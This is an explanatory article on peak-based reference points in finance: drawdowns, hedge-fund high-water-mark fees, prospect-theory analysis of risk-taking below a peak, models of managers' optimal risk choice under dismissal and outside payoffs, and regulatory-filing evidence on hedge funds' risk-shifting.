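# High-Water Marks, Drawdowns and Peak-Based Reference Points in Risk-Taking

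## What a peak-based reference point is and how it can change risk-taking

A reference point is the level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. The usual reference point for an investment is the purchase price, but it can also be the peak, the highest value that an account, a fund or a price has reached so far. An investor who bought a share at 80, watched it climb to 100 and now sees it at 90 has a gain of 10 relative to the purchase price and a loss of 10 relative to the peak.

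Peaks affect financial decisions in several ways. Hedge funds, private investment pools that fall outside the rules for ordinary mutual funds, usually pay their managers a share of profits only once the fund has passed its old peak. Some trading firms dismiss a manager whose portfolio falls a set percentage below its peak. Private investors often just remember the best price they saw and hold out for it, and programmers have written the peak into the objectives of trading software. According to economic theory, being below a peak can lead a decision-maker to take either more or less risk, depending on the circumstances. Risk appetite, the amount of risk someone chooses, shows up in leverage (investing with borrowed money), volatility (how widely returns swing), the share of wealth held in risky assets or the size of a bet.

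### Peaks and drawdowns

A peak is a running maximum. It moves up whenever the value sets a new record, and it never moves down. The drawdown is the fall from the peak to the present value, as a share of the peak. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, writes V(k) for the value of an account at date k and V_max(k) for the largest value from the start up to that date. The drawdown is then

d(k) = (V_max(k) − V(k)) / V_max(k),

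and the maximum drawdown is the largest d(k) over the whole period.

If a fund's year-end values are 100, 80, 95 and 110, its drawdown is zero at the start, 20% at 80, 5% at 95, and zero again at 110 because that is a new peak. The maximum drawdown over the period is 20%, and later gains cannot reduce it.

Returning to the peak takes a larger percentage gain than the percentage lost. The fund lost 20 on a base of 100, but it has to regain that 20 on a base of 80, which takes a gain of 25%. In general, a drawdown of d requires a gain of d/(1 − d), which is about 11% after a fall of 10% and 100% after a fall of 50%. A manager who keeps risk constant can therefore expect recovery to take longer as losses mount.

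The size of a drawdown also depends on how often the fund's value is measured. For US commodity pools, which are funds that trade futures, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 4.10 Definitions* describes the "worst peak-to-valley draw-down" as the greatest cumulative percentage decline in month-end net asset value before the fund regains its starting level. If a pool reaches 120 in the middle of a month but ends the month at 105, the 120 does not count as a peak under this definition, though the pool's managers and investors may still remember it as one.

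### The high-water mark in a fund's fees

In a fee contract, the high-water mark is the past peak of a fund's value, above which its manager earns a performance fee. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998), in *High Water Marks*, put the usual performance fee at 15% to 25% of new profits. Managers also collect an annual management fee, typically 1% to 2% of assets, whether or not the fund gains.

Suppose the fund that went from 100 to 80, 95 and 110 charges a 20% performance fee. The manager earns no fee at 80 or at 95, because the fund is still below its high-water mark of 100, even though it rose by almost a fifth between the two. At 110 the fund is 10 above the mark, so the fee is 20% of 10, or 2. If the contract paid 20% of every yearly gain with no high-water mark, investors would also pay for the recovery of earlier losses. The manager would collect 3 for the rise from 80 to 95 and roughly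 3 more for the rise to 110, or about 6 in fees on a total profit of 10.

Performance fees can be large. Goetzmann and his co-authors describe George Soros's Quantum Fund, which charged 1% of assets and 20% of new profits. In 1995 it returned 49% before fees on $3.7 billion, and its managers earned an estimated $393 million, most of it from the performance fee. The next year the fund lost 1.5%, and the managers received only the management fee of $54 million.

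A single fund can have many high-water marks at once because, as Goetzmann and colleagues explain, each investor's mark is the highest share value since that investor joined. Someone who joins the example fund at 80 has a mark of 80 and owes a fee of 3 at 95, when the founding investors owe nothing. Such a fund is below the peak for some clients and above it for others, so new money can reduce the effect of an old loss on the manager's pay. Contracts also lower the mark in proportion when a client withdraws money, and some raise it each year at the rate of interest, so a fund whose value stays flat falls further below it.

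Some contracts let a fund reset its high-water mark. ESMA's *Guidelines on performance fees in UCITS and certain types of AIFs* (2020), which the European Union's securities regulator wrote for funds open to the general public, define the high-water mark as the highest net asset value per share or unit. They also provide for a "performance reference period", at the end of which a fund can cancel the obligation to make up past losses. If the example fund reset its mark to 80, its manager would earn a fee of 3 at 95. ESMA also describes a separate "high-on-high" model, in which the fund has to exceed the value at which the manager last earned a fee. A brief high between two payment dates raises a true high-water mark but not a high-on-high mark.

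### One bet, judged from different reference points

Suppose an account started at 80, peaked at 100 and now stands at 90. Its owner can leave the money alone or bet on a coin toss that would move the account to 100 or 80. The average result is 90, so the bet is fair. An owner who cared only about the average would be indifferent, and one who disliked risk to total wealth would decline. The earlier peak of 100 would not matter to either owner.

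It can matter in prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. In this theory people value gains and losses from a reference point, and final wealth has no direct role. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function a form that economists still use. For an outcome x, measured from the reference point,

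v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain, and

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss.

The exponent of 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity, which means that each dollar counts for a little less the further it lies from the reference point. A loss of 20 therefore hurts less than twice as much as a loss of 10. The factor of 2.25, the loss weight, expresses loss aversion, the tendency of a loss to count for more than a gain of the same size.

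If the owner judges from the peak of 100, declining the bet means a certain loss of 10, which has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.1. The bet offers an even chance of no loss or a loss of 20, so its value is half of −2.25 × 20^0.88, or about −15.7. The owner takes the bet because it is less painful than the certain loss.

If the owner judges from the starting value of 80, the same 90 is a gain of 10, worth about 7.6. The bet is then an even chance of gaining 20 or nothing, which is worth about 7.0, so the owner declines. An owner who has come to accept 90 as normal also declines. Measured from 90, the bet is an even chance of winning or losing 10, and because the loss weighs more than the gain, its value is about −4.7, compared with zero for declining.

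When judging from the peak, the owner gambles because the exponent, 0.88, is less than 1. Doubling a loss multiplies its weight by only 2^0.88, or about 1.84, so an even chance of the doubled loss weighs about 0.92 times as much as the certain loss. With an exponent of exactly 1, the owner would be indifferent. Loss aversion does not affect the choice, because both options contain only losses and the factor of 2.25 multiplies both equally.

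This makes the result more robust in one respect, because researchers disagree about the loss weight. Brown, Imai and colleagues collected 607 estimates of it from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, somewhat below the 1992 figure. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured it in three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in all and concluded that about half of the population is "loss tolerant", meaning willing to accept a gamble with a possible loss and a negative average payoff. Such a person might take the coin toss even with 90 as the reference point. Neither finding affects the comparison from the peak, which depends only on diminishing sensitivity. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* that the average pattern across 812 estimates from 166 papers is consistent with diminishing sensitivity.

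The effect is small, though. An owner who judges the bet from the peak values it the same as a certain 90.9, and so would give up less than 1 to play. An owner who judges it from the start values it the same as a certain 89.1. The gap widens under the other half of the theory, in which people replace probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 estimates imply a weight of about 0.42 for an even chance of a gain and 0.45 for an even chance of a loss, which moves the two figures to about 91.8 and 87.5.

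The 0.88 and 2.25 figures are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three sessions, each student chose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of certain amounts. The median student valued an even chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $42, and an even chance of winning $100 the same as a certain gain of $36. When the probability was one half or more, 87% of the choices about losses were risk-seeking and 88% of the choices about gains were risk-averse. In separate questions, the students needed a possible win of about $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

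But in that experiment the reference point was zero, and the gambles had no history. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that "no formal theory of framing is available", so their formula describes the effects of a reference point but doesn't predict which one a person will adopt. Some evidence that people judge from a peak comes from sales of homes and shares. In *At the Top of the Mind*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues (2025) find that owners treat the highest price during their ownership as a reference point alongside the purchase price.

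### Pay, limits and the sense of loss

The account's owner responds to the peak because falling below it feels like a loss. A peak can also affect risk-taking through a contract that pays only for new highs, or through a drawdown limit or penalty. A drawdown limit is a rule that cuts someone's capital or dismisses them if they fall a set percentage below the peak. A drawdown penalty subtracts points from a learning program's reward when the program is below the peak or falls further below it.

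These routes lead to different choices even in the simplest case. Suppose the account at 90 belongs to a fund, which can also take a second coin toss that leads to 110 or 70. This bet is also fair, but it is twice as large, and a win takes the fund above its old peak. The table compares the two bets for three decision-makers, each of whom responds to the peak by only one route. The manager on a performance fee has no later fees to consider.

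| How the peak enters | Coin toss to 100 or 80 | Coin toss to 110 or 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay: 20% of any value above 100 | No fee either way; indifferent | A fee of 2 half the time; accepts |
| Limit: no fall of more than 15% below the peak | A loss would break the limit; declines | A loss would break the limit; declines |
| Sense of loss: prospect-theory value, judged from 100 | −15.7 against −17.1 for standing still; accepts | −18.6 against −17.1 for standing still; declines |

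The manager on a fee gains nothing by only getting back to 100, so he wants a bet large enough to go past it. The owner who feels the loss bets only to get back to 100. Gains beyond that point matter less to the owner than the losses risked to reach them, so the larger bet is not worth its downside. Observers who saw only that both took more risk below the peak could easily mistake one motive for the other, but the size of the bets would help to distinguish them.

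A drawdown limit works against both. With a peak of 100 and a limit of 15%, the floor is 85. Hsieh calls the distance between the present value and the floor the cushion, and proves that a trader who must never break the limit has to keep the worst possible loss within the cushion. A bet that risks 10 is acceptable at the peak, where the cushion is 15, but too large at 90, where the cushion is 5. The trader therefore has to take less risk as the account falls. A penalty is less strict because it discourages a further drop without ruling it out, and its effect depends on how steeply the penalty rises.

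In practice, several of these routes often affect the same person. A hedge-fund manager below the high-water mark may have a performance fee to win back, investors who will leave after another loss, and some regret about not having sold at the top. The net effect on risk-taking depends on the terms of the contract, the time left and the consequences of another loss.

### Gambling for resurrection

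The most worrying response is what economists call "gambling for resurrection", which means taking more risk after losses because a large win would restore the risk-taker's position and a further loss would do them little harm. Suppose that the fund at 90 is in its last year and that its manager can take a coin toss leading to 110 or 50. The average result is 80, so the bet loses investors 10 on average. But the manager earns a fee of 2 if the bet succeeds, and nothing if it fails or if the fund stays at 90. A manager who cares only about money will therefore take the bet, even without any feeling about losses. Now suppose that the fund has a future and that the manager expects later fees worth 5, but would be dismissed and lose them if the fund fell to 50. These later fees are the manager's continuation value, the value of staying in place. The bet then adds 1 to the manager's expected pay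 this year but carries an even chance of losing 5, so the manager declines. If the dismissed manager could open a new fund and earn the same 5 there, the deterrent would disappear. What a manager gets after dismissal or departure is called the outside payoff, and the better it is, the less the manager has to fear from failure.

The same contract can therefore make a manager cautious or reckless. In *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, Drechsler works out the best strategy for a manager who wants only to maximise fees. As the fund falls further below its mark, the manager either continuously reduces risk ("derisking") or increases it ("gambling"). Which pays better depends on when investors dismiss the manager, how fast they withdraw money, the payoff available to the manager outside the fund, the management fee, and how much return the manager's strategy earns for the risk it takes.

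## The high-water-mark contract: what a fee-maximising manager would do

Economists usually study the high-water-mark contract by asking what a manager would do if he cared only about the money it pays him. In the first models, the performance fee is a single payment on a fixed date, and a manager who has lost money takes more risk. In later models, the job has no end date, and a manager usually takes less risk as the fund falls further below its peak. The exceptions are mostly managers who would be little worse off if they lost the job.

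### The fee as a call option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a certain date. Its owner gains if the market price ends above the strike price and loses only what they paid for the option if it ends below. A 20% performance fee pays off in the same way, so the manager in effect holds a fifth of a call option on the fund, with the high-water mark as the strike price.

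Options are worth more when the price of the underlying asset swings more widely, because the owner shares in large gains but not in large losses. Suppose a fund has a mark of 100 and one year left, and interest rates are zero. By the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, the fee is worth 0.80 if the fund stands at 100 and has a volatility of 10% a year. Doubling the volatility to 20% raises the fee's value to 1.59. If the fund has fallen to 80, the fee is worth less than 0.01 at 10% volatility and 0.24 at 20%, about thirty times as much. A manager that far below the mark has almost no chance of earning a fee unless he raises the fund's risk.

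Goetzmann and colleagues valued a high-water-mark contract and concluded that managers have an incentive to take risks. But they assumed a fixed level of risk, so their solution prices the fee without showing how much risk a manager would choose.

The economist Jennifer Carpenter analysed that choice in 2000 for a manager who dislikes risk and is paid a fixed sum plus an option on the fund. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture slides from NYU Stern, goes through her solution. The option pays nothing if the fund ends below the strike price, so the manager has no reason to finish between zero and the strike. He prefers a gamble between ruin and a value comfortably above the strike. As the fund loses money, he cuts his dollar holdings of risky assets more slowly than the fund shrinks, so their share of the fund rises, growing without limit as the fund approaches zero.

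In Carpenter's model, options do not always make a manager reckless. When the fund is far above the strike price, the manager invests much as he would invest his own money. A manager with more options takes less risk, because each option ties more of his pay to the fund's swings. In one version of the model, the manager's initial risk approaches what he would take with his own money as the payment date moves further into the future.

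Hodder and Jackwerth (2007), in *Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management*, also found that a manager's risk-taking depends on his horizon. In their model, a manager with one year left changes his risk dramatically as the fund's value changes. If he faces several yearly evaluations, he soon moderates his risk-taking as long as the fund does reasonably well, though he still gambles when the fund is close to shutting down. Jackwerth points out in *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk-Taking of Hedge Funds* that swings like the one-year manager's are typical of models with a single payment date.

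### A job with no end date

A real high-water-mark contract can pay many times, once for each new peak. Drechsler compares it to a series of call options in which each exercised option is replaced by one with a higher strike price.

Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?*, studied how a high-water-mark contract affects a risk-neutral manager, who cares only about his average pay, when the job has no fixed end date. In their model, he keeps a constant share of the fund in risky assets, however far the fund is below its mark, rather than borrowing as much as possible. They concluded that option-like pay encourages extreme risk-taking only when combined with a finite horizon.

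Each loss delays the next fee and every fee after it, so the manager has a continuation value to protect even when the current option is almost worthless.

X is the fund's value divided by its high-water mark, so it is 1 at the mark and 0.8 when the fund is 20% below it. In the Panageas–Westerfield model, the value of the manager's job is proportional to X^η, where the exponent η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.95, the job at X = 0.8 is worth 80.90% of what it is worth at the mark. A fair coin toss that moves X to 0.9 or 0.7 would lower this to 80.87% on average, so the manager declines it, although he has no dislike of risk as such. He takes risks only if they earn a positive return on average.

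The share of the fund that he puts in risky assets is

risky share = (μ − r) / (σ² × (1 − η)),

where μ is the expected return on the risky asset, r is the interest rate and σ is the asset's volatility. A risky share of 2 means that the fund has borrowed as much as it owns and invested everything. The exponent in turn is

η = δ / (δ + S²/2).

Here S is the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the interest rate divided by volatility, which measures how good the manager's strategy is. The rate at which future fees lose value to the manager is δ (delta). In Drechsler's more general version, δ is the sum of the manager's impatience, the rate at which investors withdraw money, the chance of a random closure and the management fee, minus the interest rate at which the mark grows.

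Panageas and Westerfield noticed, and Drechsler confirmed, that these formulas imply managers with weak strategies can take more risk than managers with good ones. If δ is 5% a year and volatility is 16%, a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 0.10 chooses a risky share of 6.9, while one with a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 chooses 12.8. The weaker strategy makes future fees less valuable, so the manager has less to lose.

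The constant share depends on strong assumptions, though. The model assumes that the mark resets the moment the fund passes it, whereas real contracts usually calculate fees at set dates. It also assumes that investors never dismiss the manager while any money remains, and that he has no other job to go to. Jackwerth singles out the instant reset and the absence of dismissal as limitations.

### Adding dismissal and an outside payoff

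Drechsler keeps the risk-neutral manager and the open-ended contract but lets investors dismiss the manager when X falls to a dismissal point C. If they tolerate a drawdown of up to 30%, C is 0.7. The dismissed manager receives an outside payoff, expressed as a fraction g of what the old job was worth at the mark.

A loss now has two opposing effects. It lengthens the wait for the next fee, which encourages the manager to take more risk, and it brings dismissal closer, which encourages him to take less. To see which effect is stronger, Drechsler first finds the value of the job at every distance from the mark. If there are no management fees and no random closures, that value is

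G(X) = ((X − D0) / (1 − D0))^η,

as a fraction of the job's value at the mark. The constant D0 has to make G equal to g at the dismissal point, where the manager collects his outside payoff. This gives

D0 = (C − g^(1/η)) / (1 − g^(1/η)).

The next step is to find the best amount of risk. The manager weighs the slope of G, which measures how much he gains from a rise in the fund's value, against the bend in G, which measures how much he loses from volatility. The slope is proportional to (X − D0)^(η−1) and the bend to (1 − η) × (X − D0)^(η−2). Dividing the first by the second leaves (X − D0)/(1 − η), and the best risky share turns out to be

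risky share = Panageas–Westerfield share × (X − D0)/X.

If D0 is positive, the multiple (X − D0)/X shrinks as X falls, so the manager reduces risk after losses. If D0 is negative, the multiple grows as X falls, so he takes more risk after losses. If D0 is zero, the multiple is always 1 and the risky share stays constant, as in the Panageas–Westerfield model.

Suppose the high-water mark is 100 and D0 is 0.6. The manager then behaves as if 60 of the fund's money were off limits and invests in proportion to the rest. The rest is 40 at the mark but only 20 after the fund loses 20, so he halves his risky holdings after a 20% loss. The Grossman–Zhou rule for drawdown limits has the same structure. If D0 is instead −0.1, the manager behaves as if he had an extra 10 outside the fund. A loss of 20 then reduces the total from 110 to 90, or by about 18%. He cuts his risky holdings by the same 18%,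 so they become a larger share of the fund, which has fallen by 20%.

C^η is the value the manager would place on his job at the dismissal point if investors let him carry on under the Panageas–Westerfield assumptions. If the outside payoff g is less than C^η, he tries to avoid dismissal and D0 is positive. If g is greater, D0 is negative. A stricter dismissal rule means a higher C, which raises D0 and lowers risk at every distance from the mark. A better outside payoff does the opposite.

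The role of the outside payoff fits a more general result. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that giving a decision-maker an outside option always reduces risk aversion, and that no other kind of change to a decision problem always does.

The formula comes from a draft that Drechsler circulated in 2011, three years before the article was published in a journal. It also appears in lecture slides at NYU Stern, whose reading list cites the 2014 article. *Robust risk choice under high-water mark contract* (Mu, Yan and Yang, 2023) extends the published model to a manager who distrusts his own estimate of returns. When that distrust is zero, its equation for D0 is the same as Drechsler's.

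### A worked example

Suppose that the performance fee is 20%, investors dismiss the manager after a fall of 30%, and there are no management fees or random closures. Suppose also that η is 0.95, which could describe a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 0.1 and a δ of 9.5% a year. The table shows the risky share for five outside payoffs, as a multiple of the constant Panageas–Westerfield share. The last column gives the value of the manager's job at the mark as a percentage of the fund's assets.

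| Outside payoff (g) | At the mark | 20% below | 30% below | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0 | 7% |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 106% |
| 0.713 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 143% |
| 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 620% |

Even at the mark, a manager with no outside payoff takes much less risk than in the Panageas–Westerfield model, because he already allows for the possibility of dismissal. After a 20% loss he cuts the risky share by more than half, and by the dismissal point he takes no risk. The cuts become steeper as losses mount. Drechsler therefore expects that a large shock to many hedge funds could make them all reduce their borrowing at the same time.

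The row for 0.70 describes a manager who could start a new fund on the same terms. If he could raise as much money as the old fund still held at dismissal, 70% of its peak, the new job would be worth 0.70 of the old one at its mark. This manager reduces risk slightly after losses, even though dismissal would free him from the old mark. The same holds for any dismissal point, because C is smaller than C^η when both C and η are between 0 and 1. He would have a reason to gamble only if he could raise more money after the dismissal than the old fund had left.

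With an outside payoff of 0.74, the manager does gamble, but the multiple rises only from 1.10 to 1.15. A much larger rise isn't possible in this example. The value of the job at the mark, as a fraction of the fund's assets, is

k / (η(1 + k)/(1 − D0) − 1),

where k is the performance fee, here 0.2. This is finite only if D0 is greater than 1 − η(1 + k), which is −0.14 with these numbers. The outside payoff therefore has to stay below about 0.748, and the manager gambles only if it lies between 0.713 and 0.748. Even at the upper end of that narrow range, the multiple would rise only from 1.14 at the mark to 1.20 at the dismissal point.

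A looser dismissal rule makes gambling more likely. If investors waited until the fund had lost 70% before dismissing the manager, an outside payoff of 0.40 would be enough to induce gambling, and the multiple would rise from 1.13 at the mark to 1.44 at the dismissal point. Drechsler's model therefore supports the common worry that managers who have lost most of a fund and can find another job will gamble, but only if their investors are very patient.

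The last column of the table is a reason to doubt the gambling case, because no real manager has a job worth six times the money in his fund. The figure is this high because the model has no borrowing limit and assumes that the strategy earns the same return at any size. With a volatility of 16%, the constant Panageas–Westerfield share in this example is 12.5, so the gambling manager would invest about 14 times the fund's value. Mu and colleagues raise a similar objection, reporting that leverage reaches 25 to 45 in Drechsler's gambling case and 5 to 10 in their own calculations, whereas an earlier study of actual hedge funds found an average of 2.1. They therefore analyse only the case in which D0 is positive.

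The condition for a finite value also limits which managers could gamble. D0 can be negative only if η is greater than 1/(1 + k), or about 0.83 for a 20% fee. At that fee, δ has to be more than 2.5 times the square of the Sharpe ratio. In one of his main illustrations, Drechsler assumes an expected return of 6 percentage points above the interest rate and a volatility of 16%, which makes the Sharpe ratio 0.375. With that ratio, the manager could gamble only if δ were above 35% a year, which would require him to be extremely impatient or his investors to be leaving very fast. Drechsler instead sets δ at 5%, with dismissal at 60% of the mark and an outside payoff of 0.35. The risky share then falls from about 1.7 at the mark to 1.2 when the fund is 20% below it, and to 0.2 at the dismissal point.

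The model suggests that a reasonably skilled manager with patient investors would be cautious after losses. Gambling is more plausible when the strategy earns little, or when investors are withdrawing their money quickly or are slow to dismiss a manager.

### Management fees, closures and withdrawals

Management fees give the manager another reason to keep his job. If he stopped taking risks, he would never reach the mark or the dismissal point and would keep collecting management fees. Drechsler calls the value of this income the inside payoff in his draft and the "risk-shutdown" payoff in his slides. When the inside payoff exceeds the outside payoff, D0 equals C, and the manager reduces risk to zero as dismissal approaches.

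But the management fee also takes money out of the fund, which slows its growth, makes future performance fees less valuable and so pushes the manager towards more risk. In an example with management fees of zero, 2% and 4%, Drechsler finds that higher fees increase risk near the mark and reduce it near the dismissal point. To keep the mathematics manageable, he assumes that the fee is a percentage of the high-water mark. Real management fees are a percentage of current assets and shrink after losses, so the model may overstate how much a manager near dismissal has to protect.

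A management fee can have little effect on a fund's chance of recovery. Mu and colleagues calculate that a fund 20% below its mark has a 79% chance of returning to it before losing half its peak value if there is no management fee, and a 78% chance with a 2% fee. The fee matters more when the manager doubts his own estimate of returns. Without a management fee, such doubts make him take less risk near the mark but more near dismissal, when the outside payoff seems the more likely source of money. With a 2% fee, the doubts make him more cautious and reduce his incentive to gamble after losses.

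The cost of shutting down a fund also encourages caution. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang, 2013) models a risk-neutral manager who weighs the profits from borrowing against the cost of an inefficient liquidation. He borrows less after poor performance so that the fund is more likely to survive. In the paper's calibration, management fees make up most of his pay. Performance fees matter more if he has a chance to start again with a new fund.

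Withdrawals have the opposite effect: if investors take out money at a steady rate, future fees lose value faster and the manager takes more risk at every distance from the mark. Drechsler also considers investors who withdraw faster after a loss. In his example, they take out 2% a year while the fund is within 20% of its mark and 10% a year when it is further below. The manager is dismissed if the fund falls to 60% of its mark, and the outside payoff is 0.1.

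As the fund falls below the mark, the manager in this example first reduces risk, cutting the risky share from about 1.2 at the mark to 0.55 just before the 20% threshold. Once the fund crosses the threshold, the risky share triples to about 1.7, higher than at the mark, and then falls to 0.1 at the dismissal point. It triples because δ rises from 4% to 12% when the withdrawals speed up. The manager also takes less risk at the mark than he would if withdrawals stayed at 2%, when his risky share there would be about 1.5, because he wants to avoid reaching the threshold.

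Investors can therefore cause some gambling themselves, because withdrawing money after a loss, even as a precaution, makes the fund's future less valuable to its manager. A clear dismissal point has a different effect, because the manager can still avoid dismissal by taking less risk.

### Walking away

In Drechsler's 2011 draft, a manager who is free to choose his level of risk never resigns, even when he is so far below the mark that he may have to work for years before earning another performance fee. Suppose he plans to leave when the fund has lost half of its peak value. He could instead lower that exit point and take more risk at every distance from the mark, which would get him back to the mark sooner on average. This plan is always worth more to him than leaving at the original point.

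Drechsler is more careful on this point in the published article. He writes that the option to walk away increases risk-taking, though in many cases the manager never uses it. In particular, the manager never gains from leaving to start a proportionally smaller fund. In a summary of the article, Drechsler explains that leaving is never worthwhile for a class of reasonable outside payoffs, including those that grow in line with the size of the fund. In such cases, the right to leave does not affect the manager's risk-taking.

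Limits on risk can make resigning the manager's best choice, because he can't make up for a low fund value by taking more risk. Lenders may refuse to finance larger positions, investors may cap the fund's borrowing, or the manager may restrain himself because heavy bets would alarm clients. In the *Internet Appendix for “Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks”*, a manager who may put no more than half of the fund in the risky asset leaves voluntarily before the fund falls to 40% of its mark, the point at which he would be dismissed. According to the draft, a manager leaves earlier if the limit is tighter or the outside payoff is higher.

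A risk limit can also make a manager behave as many people expect a failing manager to behave. If his D0 is negative, he raises risk as losses mount until he reaches the limit. If the fund keeps falling, he eventually resigns and collects his outside payoff. In the model, he leaves because the limit prevents him from gambling more, although investors might think he gave up because the gamble failed.

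In these versions of the model, investors follow a fixed dismissal rule, but real investors may decide when to leave based on what they expect of the manager. Chakraborty and Ray (2008), in *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts*, model a contract that either party can abandon, and they also let the manager choose how much effort to put in.

### Risk-averse managers and small steps over the mark

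Most real managers probably dislike risk to their own income, and many depend heavily on a single fund. Drechsler conjectures that a risk-averse manager would be more cautious overall but would respond to losses in much the same way. Other economists have worked out what risk-averse managers would do.

Guasoni and Obłój (2016), in *The Incentives of Hedge Fund Fees and High-Water Marks*, consider a risk-averse manager with a long horizon. Like the risk-neutral manager of Panageas and Westerfield, he holds a constant portfolio however far the fund is from its mark. The performance fee affects only the level of risk, by moving his effective risk aversion part of the way towards 1, the value for an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of his wealth. A larger fee moves it further.

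With a fee of 20%, a manager whose own risk aversion is 3 behaves as if it were 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6. He therefore holds about 15% more risky assets than he would with his own money. If his risk aversion is 0.5, he behaves as if it were 0.6 and holds about a sixth less. A performance fee therefore leads cautious managers to take more risk and bold ones to take less, so predicting its effect requires knowing how risk-averse the manager is.

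A risk-averse manager may also prefer to pass the mark gradually. A large gain brings a large fee, but it also raises the mark, which stays up even if the fund later loses the gain. Economists call this a ratchet. Suppose a fund starts at 100, rises to 120 in its first year, falls to 110 in the second and returns to 120 in the third. A 20% fee pays 4 in the first year and nothing in the next two. If the fund instead reaches 120 by way of 107 and 113, the fees are 1.4, 1.2 and 1.4. Both paths pay 4 in total, but the second gives the manager a steadier income.

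Braun and Roche, in *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, show that the manager's best strategy in their model is to beat the mark by small amounts, because this limits how far the mark rises and smooths his income. He therefore takes relatively little risk near the mark. As the fund falls further below it, he puts a larger share of the fund in risky assets, and that share grows at an increasing rate. A higher performance fee strengthens this pattern.

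Braun and Roche also find that management fees increase risk-taking, whereas Drechsler finds that high management fees can make a manager reduce risk after losses. The results differ because the fee plays a different role in each model. In Braun and Roche's main model, the fee insures the manager by giving him an income even when his bets fail. In Drechsler's model, a failed bet can lead to dismissal, and the manager then loses the fee as well. When Braun and Roche let investors dismiss the manager after a large drawdown, he no longer keeps increasing risk as the fund falls. He either reduces risk as losses grow, or increases it after moderate losses and cuts it when dismissal is close.

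## Hedge funds below their high-water marks: what managers did

Most researchers have found that hedge-fund managers below their high-water marks take slightly more risk than managers above them, though some have found almost no difference. The difference varies from year to year and is much smaller than the one-payment models predict.

### Evidence from confidential filings

The best data come from Form PF, a confidential report that large private funds file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Andrews and Gadgil, of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, used these filings in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024) to study 10,274 fund-years (one fund observed for one year) from 2013 to 2022. The funds are large, with median net assets of about $1.1 billion.

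Andrews and Gadgil could not see the funds' actual high-water marks, so they estimated them. They assumed each fund started at its mark, then compounded its yearly returns after fees and used the highest year-end value so far as the mark. By this measure, funds were below the mark at the end of June in 37% of fund-years. They then calculated how much the volatility of each fund's monthly returns changed between the first and second halves of the year, and compared this change for funds above and below the mark.

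Volatility rose by 0.1 percentage points more in funds below the mark than in the others. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.2 points, but the results section and the regression table both give 0.1. Monthly volatility averages 4% in the sample, so the effect would take a typical fund from 4.0% to 4.1%. The estimate is statistically significant, but it measures the change relative to other funds, so in a year when markets calmed down, managers below the mark may just have reduced risk less than the others did.

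An increase of this size adds little to a manager's pay. Suppose a fund is 10% below its mark, with one year left and a 20% performance fee. By the Black–Scholes formula, increasing monthly volatility from 4.0% to 4.1% raises the fee's value from about 0.34 to 0.36 per 100 of peak value. A manager who cared only about this year's fee would raise risk much further.

The yearly estimates vary widely. Volatility rose by 0.8 points more in funds below the mark in 2022 and by 0.4 points more in 2017, but in 2020 it rose by 0.3 points more in funds above the mark. Andrews and Gadgil conclude that no single period drives their result, but the average of the ten yearly estimates, weighted by the number of funds, falls from 0.19 points to 0.11 when 2022 is excluded.

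This variation weakens their warning that a market-wide loss would push many funds below their marks at once, and that managers might then add to the turmoil by taking more risk. Markets fell sharply in the first half of both 2020 and 2022, but managers below the mark responded by taking more risk only in 2022.

Falling behind other funds had a larger effect than being below the mark. Volatility rose by 0.4 points more among the worst-performing fifth of funds in the first half of the year than among the middle three-fifths, and by 0.2 points more among the best-performing fifth. The performance fee alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it depends on a fund's own past value, not its rank. But investors compare funds and may move their money to a better one.

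### Which managers took more risk, and how

Some kinds of funds responded much more strongly than others. The table shows how much more volatility rose in funds below the mark than in funds above it, in percentage points. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from published regression coefficients that are heavily rounded.

| Feature of the fund | Low or absent | High or present |
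|---|---|---|
| Money that investors can withdraw within 30 days (none or all) | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Share owned by the five largest investors (40% or 90%) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Holdings that the manager can sell within 30 days (none or all) | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Manager's own money in the fund | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Borrowing | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Use of derivatives | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Managers below the mark took more risk when investors could leave quickly, but almost no more when investors had to wait. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that managers who fear withdrawals take more risk in the hope of recovering before investors leave. Concentrated ownership has a similar effect, probably because a manager may have to sell assets at short notice if one large investor leaves.

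On average, managers with their own money in the fund did not respond to the high-water mark. They share in any further loss, so they have more to lose from a gamble. But among the worst-performing fifth of funds, a personal stake made no clear difference.

Managers who borrowed responded less than those who didn't, although this difference is only weakly significant. Lenders may watch a losing fund closely, demand more collateral or force its manager to reduce positions. The result for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, is more surprising because managers can easily use them to increase risk. Managers in trouble may have used them mainly to reduce risk, which is also easy to do with derivatives.

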